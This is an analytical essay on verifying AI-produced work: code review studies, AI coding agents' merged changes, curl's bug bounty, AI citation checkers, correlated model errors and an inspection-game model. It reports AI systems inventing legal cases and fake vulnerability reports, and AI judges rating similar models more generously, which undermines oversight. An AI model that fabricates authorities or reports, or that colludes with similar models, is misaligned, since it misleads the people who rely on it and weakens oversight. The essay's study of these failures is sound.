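Reviewers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. Some of the difference between reviewers may therefore reflect how readily they reported a suspicion rather than how well they could tell a dangerous line from a harmless one. A project that picked reviewers by the number of bugs they found could also get more false alarms.

In 2021, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, in *Why Don’t Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, tested whether reviewers mainly recognise familiar flaws. They asked 146 participants to review a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' holidays, without mentioning security. For 80 of them, the change allowed SQL injection, an attack taught in textbooks, in which someone types database commands into an input field. The other 66 got a version that failed to reject negative numbers,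 so an employee who "bought" minus five days of holiday would receive money. Both flaws arise because the program doesn't check what the user types.

Of the reviewers given the SQL injection, 65 per cent found it, compared with 21 per cent of those given the negative-number flaw. The researchers then told those who had missed their flaw that the change contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let them look again. Another 13 found the SQL injection and seven found the negative-number flaw, but 60 reviewers never found theirs. Similarly, the *BMJ*'s peer reviewers noticed biased randomisation more often than any other error.

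A second experiment tested instructions and checklists. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people to review 160 lines of code that registered new users of a website. The code had two vulnerabilities. It could write a user's password to a log file in readable form, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an algorithm that attackers can break quickly.

| What reviewers received | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found the weak algorithm |
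|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Instruction to focus on security | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Instruction and a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Instruction and a 7-item checklist tailored to the change | 41 | 46% | 68% |

For the two flaws combined, the instruction alone raised the detection rate from 12 to 54 per cent. The paper's claim that the instruction made detection eight times more likely is based on odds, which exaggerate the difference when the rates are this high. Neither checklist significantly improved on the instruction, although the shorter one listed only items relevant to the change under review.

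A simple instruction seems to have helped these reviewers far more than a day-long workshop helped the *BMJ*'s. The comparison is a little unfair, because the instruction also told reviewers what kind of error to expect. Real code changes can be wrong in many ways, and a reviewer told to concentrate on one kind of error may neglect the others. There is a hint of this in the 2021 experiment, where the code also contained an ordinary bug that 76 of the 146 participants found in the first review. None of those who looked again after the security warning found it.

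Some reviewers in the second experiment did not see security as their job. One who missed the weak algorithm wrote that he or she would assume "there would be some separate security assessment".

Most people who opened the online studies left before finishing, and those who stayed were probably more motivated than average. But participants in both experiments were reviewing code for strangers and had no stake in the software. A team that would have to deal with any vulnerability it missed might read more carefully.

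### Tests compared with reviewers

An automated test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the one the test's author expected. It repeats the same check after every change, with almost no effort, no matter who wrote the code. But it covers only situations that somebody thought of. A test with a negative number of holiday days would have exposed the flaw that most of Braz's reviewers missed, though a programmer who thought of that test would probably have fixed the code as well.

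Tests can also reject code that works. OpenAI notes that the tests programmers submit with a change can be too strict because they are written to confirm one particular solution, so they may reject a different one that works equally well.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared test results with reviewers' judgements of the same work (METR, 2026). It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, where an AI's solutions are graded by running tests. Four maintainers, who decide which changes to accept into these projects, reviewed 296 solutions by five AI models released in 2024 and 2025. All but 31 had passed the tests. METR mixed in 47 human-written solutions that had been accepted into the projects years earlier, and did not tell the maintainers which were which.

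The maintainers would have merged only 68 per cent of the human solutions. They would have merged roughly a third to a half of the AI solutions that passed the tests. METR used the 68 per cent figure to correct for the maintainers' inconsistency and concluded that about half of the AI solutions that passed were not good enough to merge.

Some of these rejections were for clumsy code or a failure to follow the project's conventions, which tests seldom check. In other cases the maintainers said the solution broke something else or did not fix the problem. If they were right, the tests had missed serious errors as well as untidy code. However, the tests seem to have rejected few valid fixes. Maintainers looked at 31 solutions that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and thought a valid fix had been rejected for only one problem.

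METR's result does not give a detection rate for either check. The projects had already accepted all the human solutions, so when today's maintainers rejected about a third of them, many of those rejections must have been a matter of taste. The maintainers judged these solutions to be about 90 per cent of the way to something they would merge. The AI models are more than a year old, and they had only one attempt, whereas a human author can revise a change after hearing the reviewer's objections. METR also paid the maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly, which gave them a more direct reason to be thorough than most code reviewers have.

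Projects can use both checks. The Berkeley dissertation also examined nine versions of the same web application, using human review and software that attacks the running program, and concluded that the two methods complement each other. Reviewers can notice that a feature should not exist or that nobody will understand the code in a year, and tests can be rerun thousands of times to detect when something has stopped working.

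### Pull requests from coding agents

Much of the evidence about AI-written changes in ordinary projects comes from AIDev, a dataset collected from the code-sharing site GitHub and described in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025). The first version contained 456,535 pull requests by five coding agents. In popular projects, people accepted the agents' changes less often than human developers' changes. They reviewed and merged changes by one agent, OpenAI's Codex, faster than human changes, which made Li and colleagues wonder how thorough the reviews were.

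Two later studies followed merged changes to see what went wrong with them. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) looked for reverts, where a project undoes an earlier change, over 90 days. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) looked for repairs within 30 days. The first two percentage columns in the table come from Kraishan's data, and the last comes from Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, whose human figure covers a slightly shorter period.

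| Author | Pull requests | Merged | Reverted within 90 days | Repaired within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 83% | 6.1% | 5.5% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65% | 11.4% | 5.2% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59% | 10.5% | 3.2% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 54% | 14.5% | 3.7% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43% | 12.5% | 3.5% |
| Human developers | 4,027 | 76% | 11.5% | 2.3% |

Acceptance rates depend on the sample. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) covered only more popular projects and found that 6,774 of the 11,048 changes that had reached a decision were merged, or 61 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for all the agents in Kraishan's data. Projects also accept documentation more readily than changes to what a program does, according to *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026). In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*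 (2026), Claude, not Codex, had the highest acceptance rate, and merge rates rose and fell from quarter to quarter without a steady trend.

A rejected pull request is weak evidence that a reviewer caught an error. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a study in which only 35.7 per cent of rejected agent changes reflected a clear failure by the agent. Reviewers also reject duplicates or abandon pull requests. A merged change may not have had a reviewer either. Another study they cite found no recorded human review for 61.4 per cent of agents' pull requests, though the developer who gave the agent its task may have checked some of them carefully without leaving a record on GitHub.

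The missing reviews could partly explain why projects merge Codex's changes so quickly. In Kraishan's data, only 5.4 per cent of Codex's pull requests had review records, against 51.2 per cent of Copilot's. For pull requests with a human review, the median wait was one to four hours for most agents. It was 12.6 hours for Claude Code, whose typical change was also much larger, at 495 lines compared with 61 to 96 for the other agents. Copilot's changes received an average of 3.6 human reviews.

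Takerngsaksiri and colleagues provide the best comparison of later defects. They searched for fixes to files that the original change had edited, then had people and an AI model judge whether each fix repaired that specific change. Over the same period, projects repaired 3.68 per cent of agents' merged changes and 2.34 per cent of human ones. Within the same projects, the odds of repair were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for human ones, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.10 to 2.39.

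Kraishan's figures seem to contradict this, since projects reverted Codex's changes about half as often as human ones. But he counted a later edit as a revert if it touched the change's most heavily modified file and its message looked like a revert. In a busy file, some of those edits may have undone somebody else's work. The method that links each repair to a particular change is more convincing, although a repair may be trivial, unlike most reverts. Projects also give agents and people different tasks, and neither study could fully correct for that.

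The higher repair rate could mean that agents make more mistakes, that reviewers catch fewer of them, or both. To tell which, a researcher would need to know how many errors each change contained before review. Repair counts also include only the errors that someone found and fixed, here within a month of the merge. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) comes closer to an audit. It reports what a program that flags suspicious code found in 1,210 bug fixes that agents wrote and projects merged. Most of the problems the fixes introduced made the code harder to maintain. Outright bugs were less common but often severe.

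### A colleague who wants the change to ship

A code reviewer usually works on the same project as the producer and wants the project to succeed. She has reasons to let a weak change pass, because holding it up delays a feature for users and annoys a colleague who may soon review her own code. An opposing lawyer has no such reasons to let a weak argument pass. But the code reviewer also has a reason to be strict if she will have to maintain the code.

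Coding agents may weaken this second motive. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that people made 89.1 per cent of the repairs to human changes, while 69.6 per cent of the repairs to agents' changes came from the same agent. A reviewer who expects an agent to fix its own bugs loses less by missing one, though users still have to deal with the bug until it is fixed.

A company can also reward speed directly. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that he wanted AI to double engineers' productivity within a year. The chief measured productivity by merged pull requests per engineer, which gives reviewers no credit for spending time finding a reason not to merge one.

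By April 2026 the company had roughly reached the target. It was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 with 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the number per reviewer had doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month but approved roughly twice as many changes without commenting. AI reviewers took over much of the remaining work. Human review declined more at the company than in the open-source AI projects that Bodkin and colleagues studied, where the share of changes with a second reader held fairly steady.

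Reviewers seemed to check AI-written changes no less carefully than human-written ones. Among changes of similar size by the same author, those labelled as AI-written were as likely as the others to get a human review. They received about 9 per cent more comments and took about 20 per cent longer to go from first review to merge. The drop in attention affected both human and AI work, which suggests a shortage of time more than misplaced trust in AI.

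The company did not revert a larger share of its changes as human review declined, and developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but their measures would miss service failures and code that slowly becomes unmanageable. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught the bugs that people no longer looked for. Or the human reviewers may never have caught many serious bugs, in which case the company lost little by cutting back on human review, at least in the short run.

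### curl's bug bounty

A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities, which gives them something like the motive of an opposing party. The Berkeley dissertation found that Google's and Mozilla's bounty schemes for their web browsers compared favourably in cost with hiring full-time security researchers.

curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, had a similar scheme. It offered $500 for a minor vulnerability and up to $10,000 for a critical one, according to LWN, a news site about open-source software. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, thinks the top prize is why every report arrived labelled critical. Once chatbots could write a plausible report in seconds, people sent him far more of them. In January 2026 he recorded seven in sixteen hours and 20 since the start of the year, as described in ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*. A few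 described real bugs, which took time to deal with, but none described an actual vulnerability.

The project stopped paying at the end of that month. It explained, as quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, that a bounty gives people too strong an incentive "to find and make up" problems in bad faith. The scheme paid for correct reports without charging for wrong ones. If a chatbot's report took someone a minute to produce and had a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $10,000, sending it would be worth $10 on average. If each report took the maintainers an hour to check, they would spend an average of a thousand hours for every vulnerability found this way.

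Stenberg first tried to discourage the senders. He added a form asking whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four honest answers. He banned some senders, but they could return the next day under new names. Public shaming helped a little. An opposing lawyer who makes false accusations has more to lose than these senders, because she signs filings under her own name and will probably appear before the same judges again.

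Stenberg knows of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that led to corrections in curl, according to the blog post *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. The trouble came from people who left the maintainers to check what the AI had told them. curl still welcomes valid reports but no longer pays for them, so a careful researcher who needs to be paid for a week's work now has a reason to spend it on another program.

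## When the checker also uses AI

When lawyers or peer reviewers use AI to look for faults, someone still has to check every fault the AI reports, which is the same problem curl's maintainers have.

### An AI citation checker

LePhantomCite, Liu and colleagues' set of legal excerpts with planted errors, measures both how many errors an AI checker finds and how often it raises a false alarm. It combines 1,000 passages from appeal briefs with 300 AI-written statements of what a particular case decided. The researchers planted errors in half of the passages and checked the 300 statements by hand, finding 258 of them false. Altogether, 1,107 of the 4,499 citations in the set contain an error.

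The main test ran five AI models, one at a time, in a program that lets them search. The model lists every citation, quotation and claim about a case in the excerpt and marks each one as pending. At each step it chooses one of eight actions, such as looking up a citation in CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions, or searching the text of an opinion it has already found. It then updates the list, stopping when it has reached a verdict on every item or used 30 steps. GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, although the median excerpt has only two citations.

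GPT-5 found 84.4 per cent of the errors this way, compared with 58.2 per cent when it could not search. But its precision, the share of flagged items that were wrong, was only 40.8 per cent. The researchers also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 4.8 with its own search method. It found 62.8 per cent of the errors, but its precision was much higher, at 76.1 per cent.

| Planted error | Found by GPT-5 | Found by Claude Code |
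|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 100% | 93.5% |
| Citation that leads to a different case | 100% | 83.8% |
| Altered quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misdescribed holding | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| Wrong page reference | 52.8% | 3.6% |

The non-existent citations that the researchers planted were probably easier to catch than many fake citations in real court filings, because they referred to series of law reports that do not exist. A fake case in a real filing, such as *Varghese*, can have a citation that leads to a different case, but GPT-5 also caught all the planted errors of that kind.

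The researchers created the wrong page references by substituting another page of the same opinion. Looking up the citation therefore leads to the right case, and the obstacle is gaps in the free databases, where about a fifth of the opinions that the AI systems retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text. GPT-5 scored only a little over half on these errors, though this is well above the 18.2 per cent in the earlier summary by Liu and colleagues.

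A holding is what a court decided. To check one, the system has to find the relevant part of the opinion and judge whether it supports the claim in the brief. An AI model wrote the altered holdings, and some of the errors it planted were crude. In one, it replaced a statute about the District of Columbia with the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment, which makes no sense in the sentence. A lawyer who slightly exaggerates what a precedent supports would be harder to catch, so 83.2 per cent may well overstate how GPT-5 would do on real briefs.

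More than a third of the misses the researchers examined had little to do with law. They happened because GPT-5 ran out of steps, sometimes after repeating a search that had already failed. This problem could get worse with whole briefs, since the longest one the researchers collected has more than 1,000 citations.

### False alarms when errors are rare

About a quarter of the citations in LePhantomCite are wrong, far more than a careful lawyer's brief would contain. A checker's precision falls as errors become rarer, even if it works as well as before. If a share *q* of citations is wrong, and the checker flags a share *r* of the wrong ones and a share *f* of the correct ones, its precision is *rq* / (*rq* + *f*(1 − *q*)).

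The published results give a rough estimate of *f*. For every 100 wrong citations in the benchmark, there are about 306 correct ones. Claude Code catches 63 of the wrong ones and, based on its precision, also flags about 20 of the correct ones, or 6.4 per cent. The same calculation gives 40 per cent for GPT-5. These figures are approximate because the system can flag a citation's quotation and holding separately.

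Suppose a law firm uses Claude Code to check 1,000 citations, of which 10 are wrong. At the same rates, Claude Code would flag six of the wrong citations and 64 of the correct ones, so 9 per cent of its warnings would be justified. GPT-5 would catch eight of the wrong citations but also flag about 396 correct ones.

| Share of citations that are wrong | Precision of GPT-5 | Precision of Claude Code |
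|---|---|---|
| 25%, roughly as in the benchmark | 41% | 76% |
| 5% | 10% | 34% |
| 1% | 2% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% |

Claude Code could still be worth using on those 1,000 citations. The lawyer would check the 70 it flags and find six of the ten errors, which is much quicker than looking up all 1,000. The time saved depends on the kind of warning. Dismissing a false claim that a case does not exist takes a minute, but dismissing a false claim about a holding may require reading the opinion. After 20 or 30 false alarms in a row, she may also stop reading the warnings carefully. Both systems are older than the best current models, which may raise fewer false alarms.

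Missing data caused some of the false alarms. CourtListener had no match for about a tenth of the citations in the original briefs, mostly those that use Westlaw's or Lexis's own numbering. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9 per cent of the correct citations that were missing from the database, while GPT-5, which more often looked for them elsewhere, flagged 25 per cent. Someone representing herself without access to Westlaw could easily end up wrongly accusing her opponent of inventing a case.

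### AI code reviewers

In 2024 OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to point out bugs in code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported some that did not exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

*CodeReviewBench* (2026) follows 25 commercial AI code reviewers across more than four million merged pull requests. It infers their errors from what developers did next. A suggestion that the developer ignored counts as a false alarm, and a change that the developer made without the tool suggesting it counts as a miss. This lets researchers compare the tools on a large amount of real work without paying anyone to judge the code.

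But developers sometimes ignore good advice and follow bad advice. The benchmark also doesn't count a bug as a miss if neither the tool nor any person noticed it, so its recall figure can be much higher than the true detection rate. That figure could even rise when human reviewers become less careful, because they would find fewer of the bugs the tool missed. The ranking of the tools also depends on how much weight detection gets relative to false alarms, since some tools comment often and others rarely.

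*Broken by Default* (2026) started instead with known errors, in 89 pieces of AI-written code that its researchers had proved vulnerable using Z3, a program that checks logical statements. They gave each piece back to the model that had written it and asked for a security review. The models recognised 70 of the 89 (78.7 per cent) as vulnerable. This is encouraging because it means a model often notices in review a mistake it made while writing. But the request named the kind of flaw to look for, which also helped Braz's human reviewers a great deal. And all 89 pieces were vulnerable, so the test did not measure false alarms.

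A false alarm does less damage if the checker supplies evidence that someone can test. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Claude 5.5 models reviewed plausible-looking patches, some of which were wrong. Of the 232 reviews that rejected a patch, 216 included a reproduction that a maintainer can repeat in moments, either a specific input with its output or a command the model had run with its result.

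Reproducing a defect shows what the code does, but someone still has to decide whether the code should do it. In some reviews the model described the defect and approved the patch anyway, possibly because it treated the behaviour as not required by the task. A test cannot settle that disagreement, because it is about what the software is for.

### Peer reviews written by AI

AI reviewers can do some work that human reviewers usually skip. Kim and colleagues, in their study of reviews for *Nature* and its sister journals, collected scientists' remarks on AI reviewers that had read a paper's code. One scientist wrote that if the code was right, the core data in the paper was wrong, and that a human reviewer would not have opened the raw code to find this out. Another said the AI's criticism that a check was missing seemed correct, but had not read all the code and so could not rule out that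 the check was somewhere else.

The organisers of ICLR 2026 worried about reviewers who handed the whole job to AI. Reviewers could use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. ICLR warned that anyone who posted a very poor review, such as one with false claims or invented references, could have their own submissions rejected. Authors who received such a review could report it confidentially, with evidence.

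The organisers then ran two AI-text detectors on every review. When both classed a review as entirely AI-generated, the organisers told the area chair (the senior researcher handling that paper), who considered this when judging the review's quality. According to ICLR, reviewers who repeatedly submit low-quality reviews will lose their place in the reviewing pool. The organisers have not said how many reviews both detectors flagged. Pangram Labs, a company that sells detection software, estimated that about 21 per cent of the reviews were entirely AI-generated.

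Punishing bad reviews rather than AI use seems sensible. Detectors make mistakes, and they would probably miss a reviewer who got her opinions from a chatbot and rewrote them in her own words. The best AI reviewers also caught most of the errors in the planted-error experiments, so an AI-written review may contain better criticisms than a tired researcher's own. But the policy does not deal with three reviewers who separately consult the same model. Each report might be good enough on its own, and the area chair would see three people agreeing without knowing that they had all used the same model.

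### *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*

Tom Withers, a Louisiana lawyer, sued the city of Aberdeen, Mississippi, over unpaid legal fees. In late 2025 the city's lawyers filed two briefs that together cited four non-existent cases. Withers's lawyers answered one of these briefs with their own, which cited two more non-existent cases.

Judge Sharion Aycock noticed the problem when she could not find the cited cases. The *Order to Show Cause* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, 2025) required the lawyers to bring two copies of each case to a hearing. According to the court's *Sanctions Order*, this was how all four lawyers learned that their own filings contained fakes. Withers's side had a good reason to look up the city's authorities. The city's lawyers had their own money at stake, because an earlier order had made them, not the city, responsible for some of Withers's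 fees. They cited three of the fakes in a brief disputing the amount.

On each side, an out-of-state lawyer had used AI and a local lawyer had put their name to the result without reviewing it. Kathleen Wilson drafted Withers's brief with an AI program. She said she had not known that AI could invent cases, but the judge did not believe her. Kathryn Williams, for the city, had used an AI research tool. Mississippi Free Press' *AI Hallucinations Prompt Mississippi Judge to Boot All Lawyers from Case* (2026) reports that her firm required lawyers to verify the tool's output. After the judge's order, Withers's local lawyer checked every citation in his filings and found more misstatements of law, including a fake quotation.

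In June 2026 Aycock removed all four lawyers from the case. She fined them between $1,000 and $3,500 each and barred Wilson and Williams from her district for two years, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge removes 4 plaintiffs and defense attorneys over AI errors*. Wilson had already filed more invented authorities in a bankruptcy court, two months after apologising to Aycock.

The two sides used different tools and cited different fakes, so neither copied the other's mistake. Both had used AI to write, but apparently not to check. GPT-5 caught every non-existent or mismatched case in LePhantomCite, so a similar program would probably have found all six fakes.

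In a California case, *Creditors Adjustment Bureau v. All Season Power*, both sides did cite the same fake case. *Perhaps Due to the Asynchronous Thelma and Louise, Neither Side Requests Sanctions* (Volokh, 2026) quotes the judge's account. The plaintiff's brief cited the case, which AI had invented, and the defendant's reply repeated the citation. The defendant's lawyer said that nobody on that side had used AI. If that is true, they trusted the plaintiff's citation, as Torres's lawyer did in the pet custody case.

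### Correlated errors

A checker catches fewer errors if it tends to make the same mistakes as the producer. Researchers call these correlated errors. Even AI models from different companies may have them, because they learn from much of the same text.

Two good models will mostly agree because both are right, so their rate of agreement is a poor measure of how much their mistakes overlap. Suppose each answers 90 per cent of questions correctly. If their mistakes are independent, both will be right on 81 per cent of questions and both wrong on 1 per cent, so their results will match 82 per cent of the time. A standard measure takes the observed match rate, *c*, minus the rate expected by chance, *e*, as a share of the largest possible difference, which gives (*c* − *e*) / (1 − *e*). If these two models matched on 91 per cent of questions, the score would be 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5.

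*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refined this measure. The new version counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer. The paper compared 130 models and found that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike, even when different companies had developed the models.

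They also had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and this remained true after the researchers allowed for each model's accuracy. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models marked a smaller Qwen model as right 71 per cent of the time and a Llama model from Meta 67 per cent, although the Llama model was more accurate. These results are correlations. Showing that similarity causes the favouritism would require making a model less similar to its judge without making it less accurate.

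Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random choice among the wrong answers. A model acting as judge would often mark such an answer correct, because it would have given the same one.

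If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, the judges carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven model families, which makes them worth 2.2 independent judges. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, though nine independent judges of their quality would almost never have been wrong together. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the answers counted as errors are readings that many people share.

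Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested more recent models. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, each picked the better of two answers in 91 to 93 per cent of 400 pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. With that correlation, if two models are each right 92 per cent of the time, the second would also be wrong in about 60 per cent of the cases where the first is wrong. It would therefore catch only about 40 per cent of the first model's mistakes, compared with 92 per cent if their errors were independent.

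That calculation may be too pessimistic, because the reference answers can be wrong too, and every good model then appears to make the same mistake. If 4 per cent of the reference answers were wrong and the models otherwise erred independently, the apparent errors of models that scored 92 per cent would still have a correlation of about 0.43. Hossain and colleagues found that wrong labels had little effect for ten weaker judges. But those judges were wrong more than a third of the time, so a few bad labels would make much less difference for them than for stronger models.

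People share blind spots too, as the readers of the stem cell trial did, but perhaps less than models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, and cites earlier research that put the figure for people at 0.1 to 0.3. However, the people were answering different questions from the models, and a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

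Using another company's model as the checker does not seem to help much. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the top models' errors were about as correlated across companies (0.42) as within one company (0.40). Their correlation with the errors of small, freely available models was only 0.07. But the small models were much less accurate, and a vote that included them was right 91.5 per cent of the time, against 93.3 per cent for the three top models alone. Having different blind spots may therefore not make up for a checker's lower accuracy. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) notes that in code review, a second model that catches more bugs than the first did on rereading its own code may just be the better reviewer.

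These studies measured what models answer from memory and reasoning. Shared training matters much less when a checker looks up a case or runs the code, because it then has evidence from outside the model. A legal database will not contain *Varghese*, even if two models both find the case plausible. The models are more likely to share a mistake about what a difficult precedent means or whether an experiment supports its conclusion.

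### Cheaper checks and more to check

AI has made some kinds of checking very easy, such as scanning a conference's papers for fake references. It also makes writing easier, which leaves more to check. Bodkin and colleagues studied open-source AI projects and found that regular contributors who showed signs of AI use increased their code output by a median of 202 per cent in just over two years. Among the contributors they call fleet operators, whose work shows heavy automation, the share of changes that a person reviewed fell below 30 per cent.

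The AI itself could probably keep up with this growth, but the time people spend on its warnings is harder to reduce. In the law firm example, tripling the citations at the same error rate would produce about 210 warnings instead of 70, and 191 of them would be false. The firm could adjust the checker to raise fewer warnings, but the checker would then miss more errors.

AI checking looks like a clear gain for fabricated citations and bugs that a test can reproduce, because a person can confirm each warning quickly. It may help most where nobody was checking before, as in *Withers*. The case is much weaker for misdescribed precedents and flawed experiments, because a person needs longer to assess each warning, and a second model is more likely to share the first one's mistake and give no warning. A firm or journal that uses AI for the quick checks could use the time it saves to have someone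 read the opinions and the methods, but it could also take on more work instead.

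## Formal models: when an interested party will look for errors

The producer of AI-generated work has to decide whether to verify it without knowing whether anyone else will check, and an opposing lawyer has to decide whether to pay for a check before she knows if there are errors to find. Economists model this kind of situation as an inspection game, in which one side chooses whether to take care and the other chooses whether to pay for checking. They have mostly applied the model to crime, tax evasion and shirking at work, but it fits a lawsuit fairly well.

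### The two choices

Suppose an AI-drafted brief contains an error with probability *e*. The producer can pay *c* to verify the draft, which removes any error, or file it unverified. The opponent can pay *k* to check the brief. If she checks and there is an error, she finds it with probability *d*. If she finds it, she gains *R* and the producer loses *F*. She cannot tell from reading the brief whether the producer verified it.

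If opponents check with probability *y*, a producer who skips verification expects to lose *y* × *edF*. Skipping is worthwhile if that loss is less than *c*. If producers skip verification with probability *x*, an opponent who checks expects to gain *x* × *edR*. Checking is worthwhile if that gain is more than *k*.

Neither side can settle on one choice. If producers always verified, opponents would stop checking, and producers would then have no reason to verify. Once producers stopped verifying, opponents would check everything, and producers would start verifying again.

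 *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) gives the general form of the game, which has a single equilibrium. In it, each side randomises at exactly the rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing:

- opponents check with probability *y* = *c* / (*edF*)
- producers skip verification with probability *x* = *k* / (*edR*)

Over many lawsuits, *x* can be the share of producers who skip verification and *y* the share of opponents who check, so no individual has to choose at random.

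A filed brief contains an error only if the AI made one and the producer skipped verification. The probability of this is *x* × *e*, which equals *k* / (*dR*) as long as *x* and *y* are both below one. Within that range, it does not depend on the AI's error rate or the producer's penalty.

### A worked example

Suppose a check costs the opponent $200 and finds 80 per cent of errors, and finding an error is worth $5,000 to her client. Verification costs the producer $300, and getting caught costs him $10,000. If 25 per cent of AI drafts contain an error, producers skip verification 20 per cent of the time and opponents check 15 per cent of briefs. The share of filed briefs with an error is 200 / (0.8 × 5,000), or 5 per cent.

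The other rows of the table change one number at a time. The last column is the detection rate, which equals *y* × *d*.

| Change from the example | Producers who skip | Opponents who check | Briefs filed with an error | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 15% | 5% | 12% |
| AI drafts wrong 10% of the time | 50% | 37.5% | 5% | 30% |
| Penalty doubled to $20,000 | 20% | 7.5% | 5% | 6% |
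| Verification costs $150 | 20% | 7.5% | 5% | 6% |
| Opponent gains $10,000 | 10% | 15% | 2.5% | 12% |
| AI drafts wrong 4% of the time | 100% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Opponent gains $500 | 100% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Penalty cut to $1,000 | 100% | 100% | 25% | 80% |

A better AI model does not at first reduce the errors in filed briefs, because producers respond by verifying less. Once AI drafts are wrong less than 5 per cent of the time, opponents stop checking, because checking is no longer worthwhile even if every producer skips verification. Every remaining error then goes undetected.

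Doubling the penalty does not reduce errors either. It halves the amount of checking, since a smaller chance of a larger loss is enough to deter producers. This could badly mislead anyone who relies on a record of caught cases. Of 1,000 briefs in the original example, 50 contain an error and opponents catch six. With the larger penalty they would catch three, although lawyers filed as many errors as before. With the better AI model they would catch 15.

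The opponent's gain does affect errors. Doubling it halves them, and so would halving the effort her check takes. Software that makes verification easier for the producer only leads opponents to check less. That conclusion is hard to believe if verification becomes so easy that lawyers do it out of habit, but it suggests that citation checkers may prevent more errors when the opponent uses them.

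Checkers need a larger reward to look for errors that are harder to find. Suppose that checking a brief for a misdescribed precedent costs an opposing lawyer $1,000 in reading time and catches the error, if there is one, half the time. If catching it is worth $5,000, checking is worthwhile only when at least 40 per cent of briefs contain such an error. If only 25 per cent do, the lawyer will not check.

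Peer reviewers gain almost nothing from finding an error, so under this model they would never check. Yet the *BMJ*'s reviewers found 29 per cent of the major errors. Evidently a sense of duty or an interest in the subject motivates them to do some checking. Those motives are probably weaker for looking up references, which is tedious.

### Do larger penalties deter?

The political scientist George Tsebelis made the result about penalties well known in research on crime. The usual economic argument was that criminals weigh the gain from a crime against the chance of being caught and the punishment, so harsher punishment should reduce crime. *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (Tsebelis, 1990) instead treats crime as a game between criminals and the police, in which each side responds to what it expects the other to do. *Penalty and Crime* (Tsebelis, 1993) reaches the same result in two more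 complicated models, one in which each side is uncertain about the other and one in which each side has more than two options.

The table shows one limit to this result. With a penalty of $1,000, a producer would rather risk getting caught than spend $300 on verification, even if opponents check every brief. Raising the penalty above $1,500 makes verification worthwhile and cuts errors from 25 to 5 per cent. Raising it further has no effect. A court that has been issuing token fines could therefore reduce errors by raising them enough to make verification worthwhile.

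The result also holds only if the penalty is separate from the opponent's reward. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent* (2016) objects that the two sides' payoffs are not independent, particularly in tax evasion. The same is true in court when the judge orders one side to pay the other's fees. If the producer had to pay the opponent an extra $5,000, the opponent's gain would rise to $10,000 and errors would fall to 2.5 per cent, but if the money went to the court, errors would stay at 5 per cent.

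A fee award that only covers the opponent's costs reduces errors much less. Repaying her the $200 cost of each successful check would raise her gain to $5,200 and reduce errors to 4.8 per cent.

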